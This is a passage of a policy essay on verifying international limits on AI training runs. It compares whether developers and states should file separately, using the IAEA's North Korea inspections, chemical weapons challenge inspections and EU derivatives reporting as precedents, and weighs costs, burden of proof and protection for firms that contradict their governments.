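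By July, inspectors' samples contradicted North Korea's declaration, according to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993). The composition of the waste implied undeclared plutonium, and the declared plutonium implied waste the inspectors had not seen. Blix compared the waste and the plutonium to "two gloves which don't match". The inspectors could not tell from the samples whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

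The agency tried informal methods first. In September North Korea let two officials visit what looked like a one-storey military building. American satellite pictures later showed that it had a lower floor hidden by landscaping. Other pictures showed a second suspected waste site being covered with earth, trees and shrubs. Blix asked for another informal visit because he thought North Korea would find it more acceptable than a formal inspection, but the agency did not get access after months of meetings and cables.

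North Korea argued that the sites were military and that the agency should not use information from a third party. The agency answered that its own samples had raised the doubts, so it could not ignore the pictures. It offered to protect military secrets but said that a military label did not exempt a site from inspection.

On 9 February 1993 Blix formally requested a special inspection. The agreement allowed one if the state's information and explanations were not adequate for the agency to do its job, so Blix did not have to prove that North Korea was hiding plutonium. On 25 February the agency's governing board called access essential and urgent, and asked Blix to report back within a month. (Fischer gives the deadline as three months, but the agency's own report from the time is probably more reliable.)

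On 12 March North Korea announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the board found it non-compliant and referred the case to the UN Security Council. Fischer reports that on 11 May the Council voted 13 to none, with China and Pakistan abstaining, to "invite" North Korea to meet its obligations.

North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the treaty in June but never allowed the special inspection. In May 1994 it unloaded its reactor's fuel so hastily that inspectors could no longer reconstruct the reactor's history, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*. The board suspended most technical assistance on 10 June, and three days later North Korea left the agency. That October, a deal with the United States froze the programme but put off the inspection for at least five years. The agency never managed to verify the 1992 declaration.

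In the North Korean case, comparing the declaration with the samples worked very well, but almost everything after that failed. Seven months passed between the first inconsistencies and the formal request, which gave North Korea time to cover up the second site. An AI body would need to act much faster because its evidence is easier to destroy. Blix pointed out that a few kilograms of plutonium are no larger than a fist, but separating each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. By contrast, a training run leaves logs, meter readings and a model that fits on a few disks.

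### Challenge inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has stricter rules for such disputes. Under its Article IX, a member with doubts about another can ask for clarification, directly or through the OPCW's Executive Council, and the other member must answer within ten days. Any member can also request a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory without consulting that member first.

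The inspected state has no right to refuse. The 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in that vote.

| | Nuclear special inspection | Tuna review | Chemical challenge inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | The agency | Australia and Japan, by agreement | Any member |
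| What justifies it | The state's information is inadequate | Whatever the two governments accept | A concern about possible non-compliance |
| Can the state refuse? | Not once the board calls access urgent, but North Korea did | Yes | No |
| What happened | Referral to the Security Council, no access | A quota cut | No member requested one in the treaty's first 25 years |

A member that requests a challenge inspection makes a public accusation, may have to reveal its intelligence, and looks foolish if inspectors find nothing. An AI body's staff should therefore be able to start an inspection themselves when a discrepancy remains unexplained after 60 days. Inspections would then be more routine and less insulting, although governments might be reluctant to give international staff that power.

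The chemical rules on access would also need changing, because they let the host protect secrets by covering equipment and logging off computer systems, which would defeat an inspection of an AI cluster. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues call the general problem a transparency-security tradeoff, because states believe that the openness needed to prove compliance makes them less secure. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre, checked by all sides, that can run tests without exposing secrets, but they think the wider system would take a few years of serious effort to get working. Until then, a treaty could let the host hide model weights and code but not the records of when each chip was busy.

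### Weighing the evidence

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026), a paper for a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, describes how the IAEA evaluates each country roughly once a year. Its analysts compare information supplied by states, information collected by the agency's inspectors, and information from all other sources, such as news reports, scientific articles and what governments say about each other. Part of this last group comes from a database that gathers open-source material twice a day, which analysts check by hand.

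Krawec recommends a similar comparison for AI, using open sources, voluntary disclosures and outside measurements or inspections. He treats agreement between these streams as grounds for confidence but offers no formula for when they conflict. In the North Korean dispute, the agency trusted its own samples over the declaration, and it took the satellite pictures more seriously because they could explain what the samples showed.

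When the firm's filing and the state's filing disagree, staff should check which one better fits the evidence that neither party produced for the filing. Both filings would be declarations, so even when they match, they should not outweigh a reliable meter reading that contradicts them.

A suspicious result from one outside source can justify an inspection but not a penalty, even when definitions are good. In the earlier example with 1,000 pairs of filings and good definitions, 12 mismatches involved a false filing and 29 were honest. For a rough calculation, suppose electricity records look suspicious in 80% of the false cases and 20% of the honest ones. About ten false cases and six honest ones would then look suspicious, so a suspicious case would have a 62% chance of being false. With poor definitions and 294 honest mismatches, the chance would be only 14%.

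### Who has to prove what, and who can block a finding

A developer cannot easily prove that it did not carry out a run. But if the body has to prove every violation, a party can win by destroying its records. The burden of proof could therefore shift during the procedure. An unexplained discrepancy would be enough for the body to demand records, and the parties would then have to account for how they used the chips. To punish a party for a false filing, the body would have to show that the filing was false and that the party probably knew it.

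The body also needs a finding for cases it cannot settle. In April 1993 the IAEA's board found that North Korea had refused access it was obliged to give, and that the agency could not verify that no nuclear material had gone into weapons. The board did not find that North Korea had built a weapon or diverted plutonium to one. An AI body could similarly report that it was "unable to verify" a run. That finding should lead to closer monitoring, because otherwise a dishonest party would welcome it.

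The countries with the most to hide may also hold the most voting power in the international body. In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China are the first members of the Executive Council that governs the agreement. If a finding needed both votes, each could block any finding against itself or its developers. Referral to the UN Security Council would not help, because both countries have a veto there. Fischer thought the Security Council had been reluctant to enforce the rules even against North Korea.

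The chemical treaty's voting rule is a better model. Staff would publish a finding of fact unless a large majority voted to stop it, and the accused state would not vote. Member states would still decide the consequences. A great power could still refuse a penalty, but it could not suppress the facts. The United States and China might refuse to join on these terms. A treaty that gave them a veto could still deal with other countries' developers.

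### Consequences

The tuna commission had an effective sanction because Japan wanted to keep fishing. The IAEA could take little away from North Korea except technical assistance, and North Korea could leave. An AI agreement that set annual training limits could copy the commission's quota cut. A developer that hid the July run of 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP might lose twice that amount from the next year's allowance, which would fall from 6 × 10²⁶ to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

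The penalty has to fall on the party that filed falsely. In the invented case, the developer reported the July run and the government did not. Cutting the developer's allowance would punish it for telling the truth, so the international body would have to penalize the government for shielding, for instance with extra inspections or the loss of its vote.

### A firm that contradicts its government

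In that case, the developer's government could retaliate by cancelling contracts, delaying permits, opening a tax investigation or prosecuting staff for revealing secrets. It could also press the developer to "correct" its filing by deleting the July run. The two filings would then match, and the body would lose its evidence.

Besides keeping the original filing, the body should leave the case open after a correction until the developer has shown what the chips were doing in July. A deletion soon after the government learned of the discrepancy would be a reason to investigate further. A government would then gain less from forcing a developer to change its filing, though it could still punish the developer out of anger.

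Confidential queries could delay when the government learns what the developer filed. If staff ask the ministry about a July run missing from its filing, they reveal that the developer reported one. They could instead ask every government to account for each large cluster month by month, including clusters whose filings match. This adds paperwork for everyone. It also protects a company poorly in a country with only one or two large developers, or where the ministry already knows about the run and expects the question.

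Employees need protection too, since a government can threaten the person who signed the filing. The treaty could forbid prosecution for an honest filing, let staff speak to the body without a government official present, and treat retaliation as a separate violation. Domestic law would also have to change. China's Data Security Law, for example, forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement authorities without official approval.

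Leniency for the first party to correct a false filing could break up an agreement to lie. Competition authorities use a similar rule against price-fixing cartels, in which the first company to confess can escape a fine. In the earlier example, a formal finding cost a developer $400 million, and one discrepancy in five led to a finding. Once the body has noticed a discrepancy, the developer's expected loss from staying silent is $80 million, so confessing has to cost it less than that to be attractive.

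Leniency toward a government can also protect an honest developer. If the ministry can add the missing run within 30 days and say that it had not known about it, it has less reason to retaliate against the developer. Some governments that had been shielding their developers would escape blame, but the body would still get a true filing, and it could count how often each ministry added runs only after someone asked.

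None of this gives the body real power over a government determined to punish a company, because the government controls the police, the courts and the power supply. A company that has seen a competitor punished for an honest filing will probably match its government's figures from then on, so no discrepancy will appear. In the tuna case, Polacheck and Davies cite a Japanese industry leader acknowledging the unreported catches in July 2007, nine months after the government accepted the quota cut.

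The body can reduce the risk that a state retaliates against a company whose filing contradicts its own by not using the company's filing as evidence. It can use that filing to decide where to look, then build the case on chip sales, satellite pictures or its own inspection, much as the IAEA relied on its samples when North Korea objected to outside information. A legal duty to file also helps, because the company can tell its government that it had no choice. A government has more to lose by retaliating when the developer has foreign customers and investors who would notice.

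This reply is fairly convincing for a private company in a country with independent courts. It is much weaker for a company that depends on its government for chips or contracts, and it fails for a state laboratory. In those cases the body should treat the company's filing as little more than a second copy of the state's, and put its effort into inspections and outside evidence.

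## What does the second filing cost, and when is it worth it?

The staff and money that go into a second filing could go to inspections or outside evidence instead. Where states already report, adding a developer filing is cheap because the developer has its own logs. A state filing costs more to add to existing developer reports, because comparing the two is of little use unless the government gathers its own evidence.

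### Who pays

| Who pays | Main costs | Likely size |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Staff time, legal checks, delay | Small, unless runs have to wait |
| Government | Experts, meter readings, customs and permit records | Probably the largest regular cost |
| International body | Matching, queries, secure storage | Moderate |
| Everyone | Another copy of sensitive data to protect | Small in most years, very large after a leak |

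The most useful official estimate of developers' paperwork comes from a rule that the US Commerce Department proposed in September 2024 and that never took effect. It would have required detailed reporting under an executive order that President Trump later revoked. In its Federal Register notice (2024), the department estimated that the reports would take 5,000 hours a year across all companies, and that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time. With 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or two months of one employee's time. At an assumed $200 an hour, the total would be $1 million a year.

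Companies would have told the department every quarter about any run of more than 10²⁶ operations planned for the next six months, and about any very large cluster. The department would then have sent questions, and companies would have had 30 days to answer them, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven to clarify one. The notice doesn't break down its estimate of 5,000 hours, which covers reports to only one government.

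Even if the department was wrong by a factor of ten, the paperwork would be cheap compared with the training. The spring run in the first invented case used 240 million chip-hours, which would cost $480 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. One company's 333 hours would cost about $67,000, or 0.014% of the cost of the run.

At the earlier example's rate of $2 million a day, a one-day delay would cost a developer thirty times as much as a year of paperwork. So unless the agreement requires approval before training, a developer should be able to start as soon as it has filed.

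Inconsistent statements create a legal risk. In the second invented case, a developer could truthfully file a total of 2.4, 3.0 or 4.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, depending on which work counts. If it gives one figure to the international body and another to a domestic regulator, a prosecutor or shareholder could present the gap as evidence of a lie. The company's lawyers would want to check every filing against its other statements, and might advise giving the vaguest answer the rules allow. The treaty could reduce this risk by requiring a counting rule with each total and barring penalties for differences that those rules explain.

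The government's costs are harder to estimate. For example, ten specialists at $250,000 each and $1.5 million for meter, customs and permit records would cost $4 million a year, four times the estimate for all developers combined. A country with one large cluster would need many of the same skills as a country with twenty, so it would pay much more per run.

The matching itself should require few staff. If the body received filings on 50 runs a year and spent 200 hours investigating each of 15 mismatches, it would need about two full-time employees.

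The international body may spend more on protecting the data than on comparing it. The Commerce Department called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public for advice on how to store it. If a developer, a government and the international body each had a 2% chance of a leak in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 6%, rather than 2% for the developer alone. The body would also be an unusually attractive target, since it would hold the filings of rival companies and countries in one place.

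Leaving out fields that nobody can compare would limit the damage from a leak. A government has almost no information of its own with which to check a developer's description of its training data, and a leaked security plan would help an attacker. A cluster's location is less secret. Belfield points out that a cluster drawing a gigawatt of power is too large to be the best choice for anything except frontier training, and that its power supply is often visible in satellite images.

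### Is the burden on developers small?

Belfield's 2024 paper on international institutions argues that rules based on computing power burden very few companies, because only a few can carry out frontier runs, and only once or twice a year. These companies also already have the information. The Commerce Department's estimate broadly supports this, but the burden depends on where the threshold is, how many authorities want a report and how often plans change.

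In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) objected on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, that thresholds based on computing power could burden open-source projects and miss some high-performing models. The burden on open-source projects would probably have been small at the proposed rule's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, since the Commerce Department expected it to reach only well-resourced technology companies. It would be much larger under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, whose threshold of 10²² FLOP is low enough to cover many universities and start-ups. Any threshold could miss some high-performing models, and a second filing wouldn't catch them, because neither the developer nor the state has to report a run below the threshold.

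Overlapping duties weaken the argument further. The American proposal had a threshold ten times the EU's, and fixed quarterly reporting dates instead of the EU's two-week deadline. A developer subject to both would have had to track two sets of deadlines and check the same run against two thresholds, and a treaty would add a third set of rules. Even if the company has all the information, it still has to work out what each authority means by a training run.

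Plans also change quickly. Suppose a developer expects three reportable runs in a year and files an opening and a closing report on each, six reports in all. If each plan changes twice and every change needs an update, the total rises to twelve. If two governments and the international body each want every version, it rises to 36. Belfield's "once or twice a year" dates from 2024, and continuous model updates have made runs harder to count.

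An agreement could avoid most of these updates by requiring one only when the expected total crosses a threshold or the end date moves by more than a month. The state does not need to report plans at all. A ministry can learn about a plan only from the developer, so its filing would add no evidence.

### One report or two: derivatives

Financial regulation is a good test of whether reporting costs little for companies that already hold the information. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of oil. Both parties know the terms. Since 2014 the European Union has required both to report each contract to a trade repository, a company that stores the reports and compares them. American rules mostly require only one party to report, usually the dealer. This spares the dealer's customers the work but leaves no second report to compare.

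The news site Risk.net used a freedom of information request to obtain what it believed was the first official European matching rate, which it published in *Data reveals Emir swaps report matching rates at 40%*. It thought such a low rate called the value of two-sided reporting into question.

The rate has risen a good deal since then. The table shows the share of reports that a repository could pair with a report from the other party.

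| Date | Share of reports paired |
|---|---|
| February 2020 | 40% |
| January 2021 | 53% |
| After Brexit | About 60% |
| Mid-2024 | About 70% |
| End of 2025 | About 88% to 90% |

All the figures come from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's financial markets regulator. Cappitech, a company that helps firms file reports, published those up to the period after Brexit. The later ones are derived from the share of unpaired reports given in ESMA's *Report on quality and use of data 2025* (2026). The reporting rules changed in 2024, so the older and newer figures may not be strictly comparable.

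Pairing requires only that the two reports name the same parties and trade number, so paired reports can still give different prices. ESMA's explanations for the low rates, as listed by Cappitech, include parties failing to share trade numbers, misidentifying each other, and reporting too much or too little. From 2024 the repositories had to compare 149 fields instead of 53, according to S&P Global's *EMIR REFIT Reconcilable Fields & ESMA Data Quality Report* (2023).

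ESMA credits much of the recent improvement to a common electronic format and to work by regulators. In one campaign, it asked 18 national authorities to contact 86 firms about 228 reporting problems. A year later, the number of misreported contracts had fallen by at least half for 149 of these problems (65%). Fines probably mattered less, since fines for breaking the derivatives reporting rule totalled only €90,000 across the EU in 2024. An AI body should therefore expect to spend more time on formats and follow-up than on punishment, at least for innocent errors.

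ESMA notes that when two parties report different numbers of trades, regulators cannot tell in advance which one made the mistake. They usually have to contact both, and a cross-border trade may involve two national authorities.

A matching rate also can't show which system produces more accurate data. If an American report has a wrong price, there is no second report to compare it with, so the error may never appear in any statistic. European rates were low partly because the second report was exposing bad data, and partly because firms hadn't agreed on trade numbers.

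### The European review

In June 2025 ESMA began a review of three overlapping sets of reporting rules, two of which require reports from both parties. ESMA's *Final Report On the Call for Evidence on a comprehensive approach* (2026) identifies two-sided reporting as one of the three largest sources of cost, along with frequent rule changes and duplicate reports under different laws. Firms found filing expensive, but they spent more on reconciliation, which involved matching reports, investigating differences and sending corrections, often with dedicated staff and software.

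Reporting under all three sets of rules costs firms between about €1.0 billion and €4.2 billion a year. This is a rough estimate, which ESMA made by scaling up a survey of 30 organisations in three different ways. The supervisory authorities that use the data and answered a parallel survey spend about €19 million a year between them, so firms pay at least fifty times as much. For large reporting firms, adapting to new rules costs about as much as the reporting itself.

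These numbers weaken the argument that reporting is cheap for anyone who already has the information. Derivatives traders already have it, yet much of their cost comes from formatting it and resolving differences with the other party. But AI reporting would involve far fewer filings. ESMA's *2025 Report on Quality and Use of Data* (2026) counts 184,000 parties reporting derivatives and an average of 35.6 million open positions. An AI body might receive 50 pairs of filings a year, and its staff could settle many of the differences by telephone.

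ESMA considered ending two-sided reporting but decided against it because two independent reports let supervisors check whether the data are consistent and complete. It instead recommended that when a bank or other financial firm trades with a non-financial company, the financial firm should report for both. Non-financial companies make up about 55% of the parties required to report but account for less than 10% of reported trades, so the change would relieve many companies while affecting few trades. ESMA left the arrangements between two financial firms for later rules.

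ESMA's recommendation would make the two reports less independent than its reasons for keeping both suggest. If a bank writes both reports, they will match even when the bank is wrong. ESMA acknowledges that data quality would then depend more on firms' internal checks, and it wants repositories to stop reconciling these reports. The customer would still have to give the bank any details the bank could not know, and a separate rule would still require the parties to check their outstanding contracts with each other.

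ESMA also proposed that firms report each trade once for all three sets of rules, which it expects to cut annual costs by 22% to 24%. Most of the changes need new legislation, and even if it passes quickly, ESMA doesn't expect the full system before the second half of 2031. The projected saving covers the whole reform, so it doesn't show the cost of the second report alone.

Two parties to a derivative are better placed to check each other than a government and a developer are. The parties to a derivative are usually both private firms, neither supervises the other, and each has its own record of the contract. One party's gain is often the other's loss, so they have little reason to agree on a false price. A government knows much less about a training run than the developer does, and it may want the same false report as the developer. European experience therefore probably overstates both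 the cost of a second AI filing and how much a match would prove.

### Spending the money on inspections, audits or chip tracking

The table uses the earlier detection model to show what the body would gain by adding a state filing or a second outside source. In this example, the body already has one outside source that exposes 40 of every 100 hidden runs. The numbers are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that each check succeeds or fails independently of the others.

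| Addition | Hidden runs exposed, out of 100 | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| State filing, government knows of 60 and reports half of them | 58 | 18 |
| State filing, government knows of 60 and reports them all | 76 | 36 |
| State filing that copies the developer's form | 40 | 0 |
| Second outside source as good as the existing one | 64 | 24 |

If a state filing and a second outside source cost the same, the state filing is better when the government is honest, but the outside source is better when the government shields half of what it finds. The choice therefore depends mostly on how much the body trusts the government, and could differ by country.

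The state filing can also help inspectors decide where to go. Suppose there are 40 large clusters, one of which has carried out a hidden run, and the body can carry out eight inspections a year. If an inspection always finds a hidden run, inspecting eight clusters at random would have a 20% chance of finding it.

Suppose that comparing filings flags four clusters, and that the cluster in violation is among them 30% of the time. If inspectors visit those four and four others at random, their chance of finding it rises to about 38%. But if the government always shields the developer, the four flagged clusters all have harmless mismatches. That leaves four visits for the other 36 clusters, and the inspectors' chance falls to 11%, which is worse than if they had ignored the filings. In this example, following the comparison improves their chance only if it flags the cluster in violation more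 than 10% of the time.

Inspections and chip-based checks can also reveal things that filings cannot. Baker and colleagues divide verification of computing into checking declared work, confirming that known data centres have no unexplained activity, and looking for hidden data centres. A state filing helps mainly with the last of these.

Baker and colleagues describe two kinds of device that might attach to existing hardware and could show what the chips in a known data centre were doing. Network taps would intercept data passing between chips, and sensors would record physical signals such as power use. The strongest taps would need redesigned equipment around the chips, and the sensors would need a trusted cluster to analyse their readings. Until such devices are reliable, interviews and whistleblower programmes are probably a better use of a small budget than a large ministry unit that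 estimates FLOP totals.

It may also become affordable to track chips, because so few companies supply them. Belfield suggests giving advanced chips unique numbers, recording their owners and auditing a random sample. The same paper also proposes sending mathematical challenges to random chips in a data centre. A chip that answered too slowly might be busy with an undeclared run, though the test wouldn't show the auditor what the chip was working on. This test would work alongside a filing from the firm and wouldn't require one from the state.

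A body that suspects deception should probably spend any extra money on getting into the data centre rather than on a more elaborate comparison of forms. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors, and varied each auditor's size, number of queries and level of access to the model. Extra queries and a larger auditor helped more than deeper access when estimating whether a model treated two groups equally. But access to the model's inner layers was decisive for detecting a developer that had swapped a model's real answer for its answer to a different question. That test used simple classifiers rather than records of training runs, so the comparison with training-run reports is loose.

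Inspectors need at least one filing so that they have a declaration to check. The developer's is the natural choice because it has the details and costs little. Whether the state's filing is also worth its cost is harder to decide. The added cost is easiest to justify when the government has useful records and some history of honesty, and when the body has few other sources.

### Cheaper versions

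| Version | Main saving | Does the state filing stay independent? |
|---|---|---|
| Government signs the developer's completed form | Nearly all of the government's work | No |
| Both parties complete the same blank form separately | Time lost to different definitions | Yes |
| States file only on the largest runs | Work on smaller runs | Only if the government can identify those runs without the developer |
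| States file on randomly chosen clusters | Some staff time | Yes, if the body chooses after developers have filed |
| States report only what their own records show | Estimates of totals and other details | Yes |

The cheapest version, and the worst, is a single form that the developer completes and signs and the government countersigns to confirm that it is true. It could never reveal a discrepancy because both signatures would be on the same account, just as a bank's two reports on one trade always agree because the bank writes both. Signing would make the government more responsible for a lie, which might persuade some officials to check the form. But officials could also decide that signing is safer when they know less.

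A common blank form avoids this problem. European firms improved their pairing rates after regulators gave them one format, without having to let the other party write their reports. An AI body could give both parties the same definitions and units, then require each to complete the form before seeing the other's answers.

Limiting state filings to larger runs saves work but leaves smaller runs with only the developer's report. If developers reported every run above 10²⁶ FLOP and states only those above 10²⁷, states would file nothing on either run in the first invented case. If the government uses the developer's total to decide which runs exceed the higher threshold, a developer can avoid the second filing by understating that total. A trigger that officials can observe, such as the size of a cluster or its power supply, would work better.

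Random checks keep the filings independent but weaken deterrence. The body would have to sample clusters rather than firm filings, because a hidden run has no filing to sample. If states had to report on one cluster in five, the chance that a discrepancy exposed a hidden run would fall from 0.30 to 0.06. In the earlier example, the developer's expected loss from hiding a run would fall from $24 million to $4.8 million. To keep it at $24 million, the penalty would have to rise from $400 million to $2 billion.

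The body should choose the clusters at random after the developers have filed, so that a developer can't lie only about the ones that won't be checked. Governments would therefore have to keep meter readings and other records for every cluster, though they would need to analyze the records only for the one in five they report on.

A state filing is probably the best value when it is limited to facts the government can establish itself, such as a cluster's location, owner, monthly power use and any chip deliveries recorded by customs. It would leave out the government's estimate of total FLOP, which would often be copied from the developer or based on a guess about utilisation. The body can still calculate an upper limit from the number of chips and how long they were busy. If the meters showed a cluster at full power throughout July and the developer had reported no run, staff would have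 reason to ask what the cluster was doing.

This version would still miss a run that a developer passed off as ordinary work, and a government could leave out the power readings. It also saves less than it appears to. If the ministry in the earlier illustration needed three specialists instead of ten, its annual bill would fall from $4 million to about $2.3 million, because it would still have to pay for the meter, customs and permit records.
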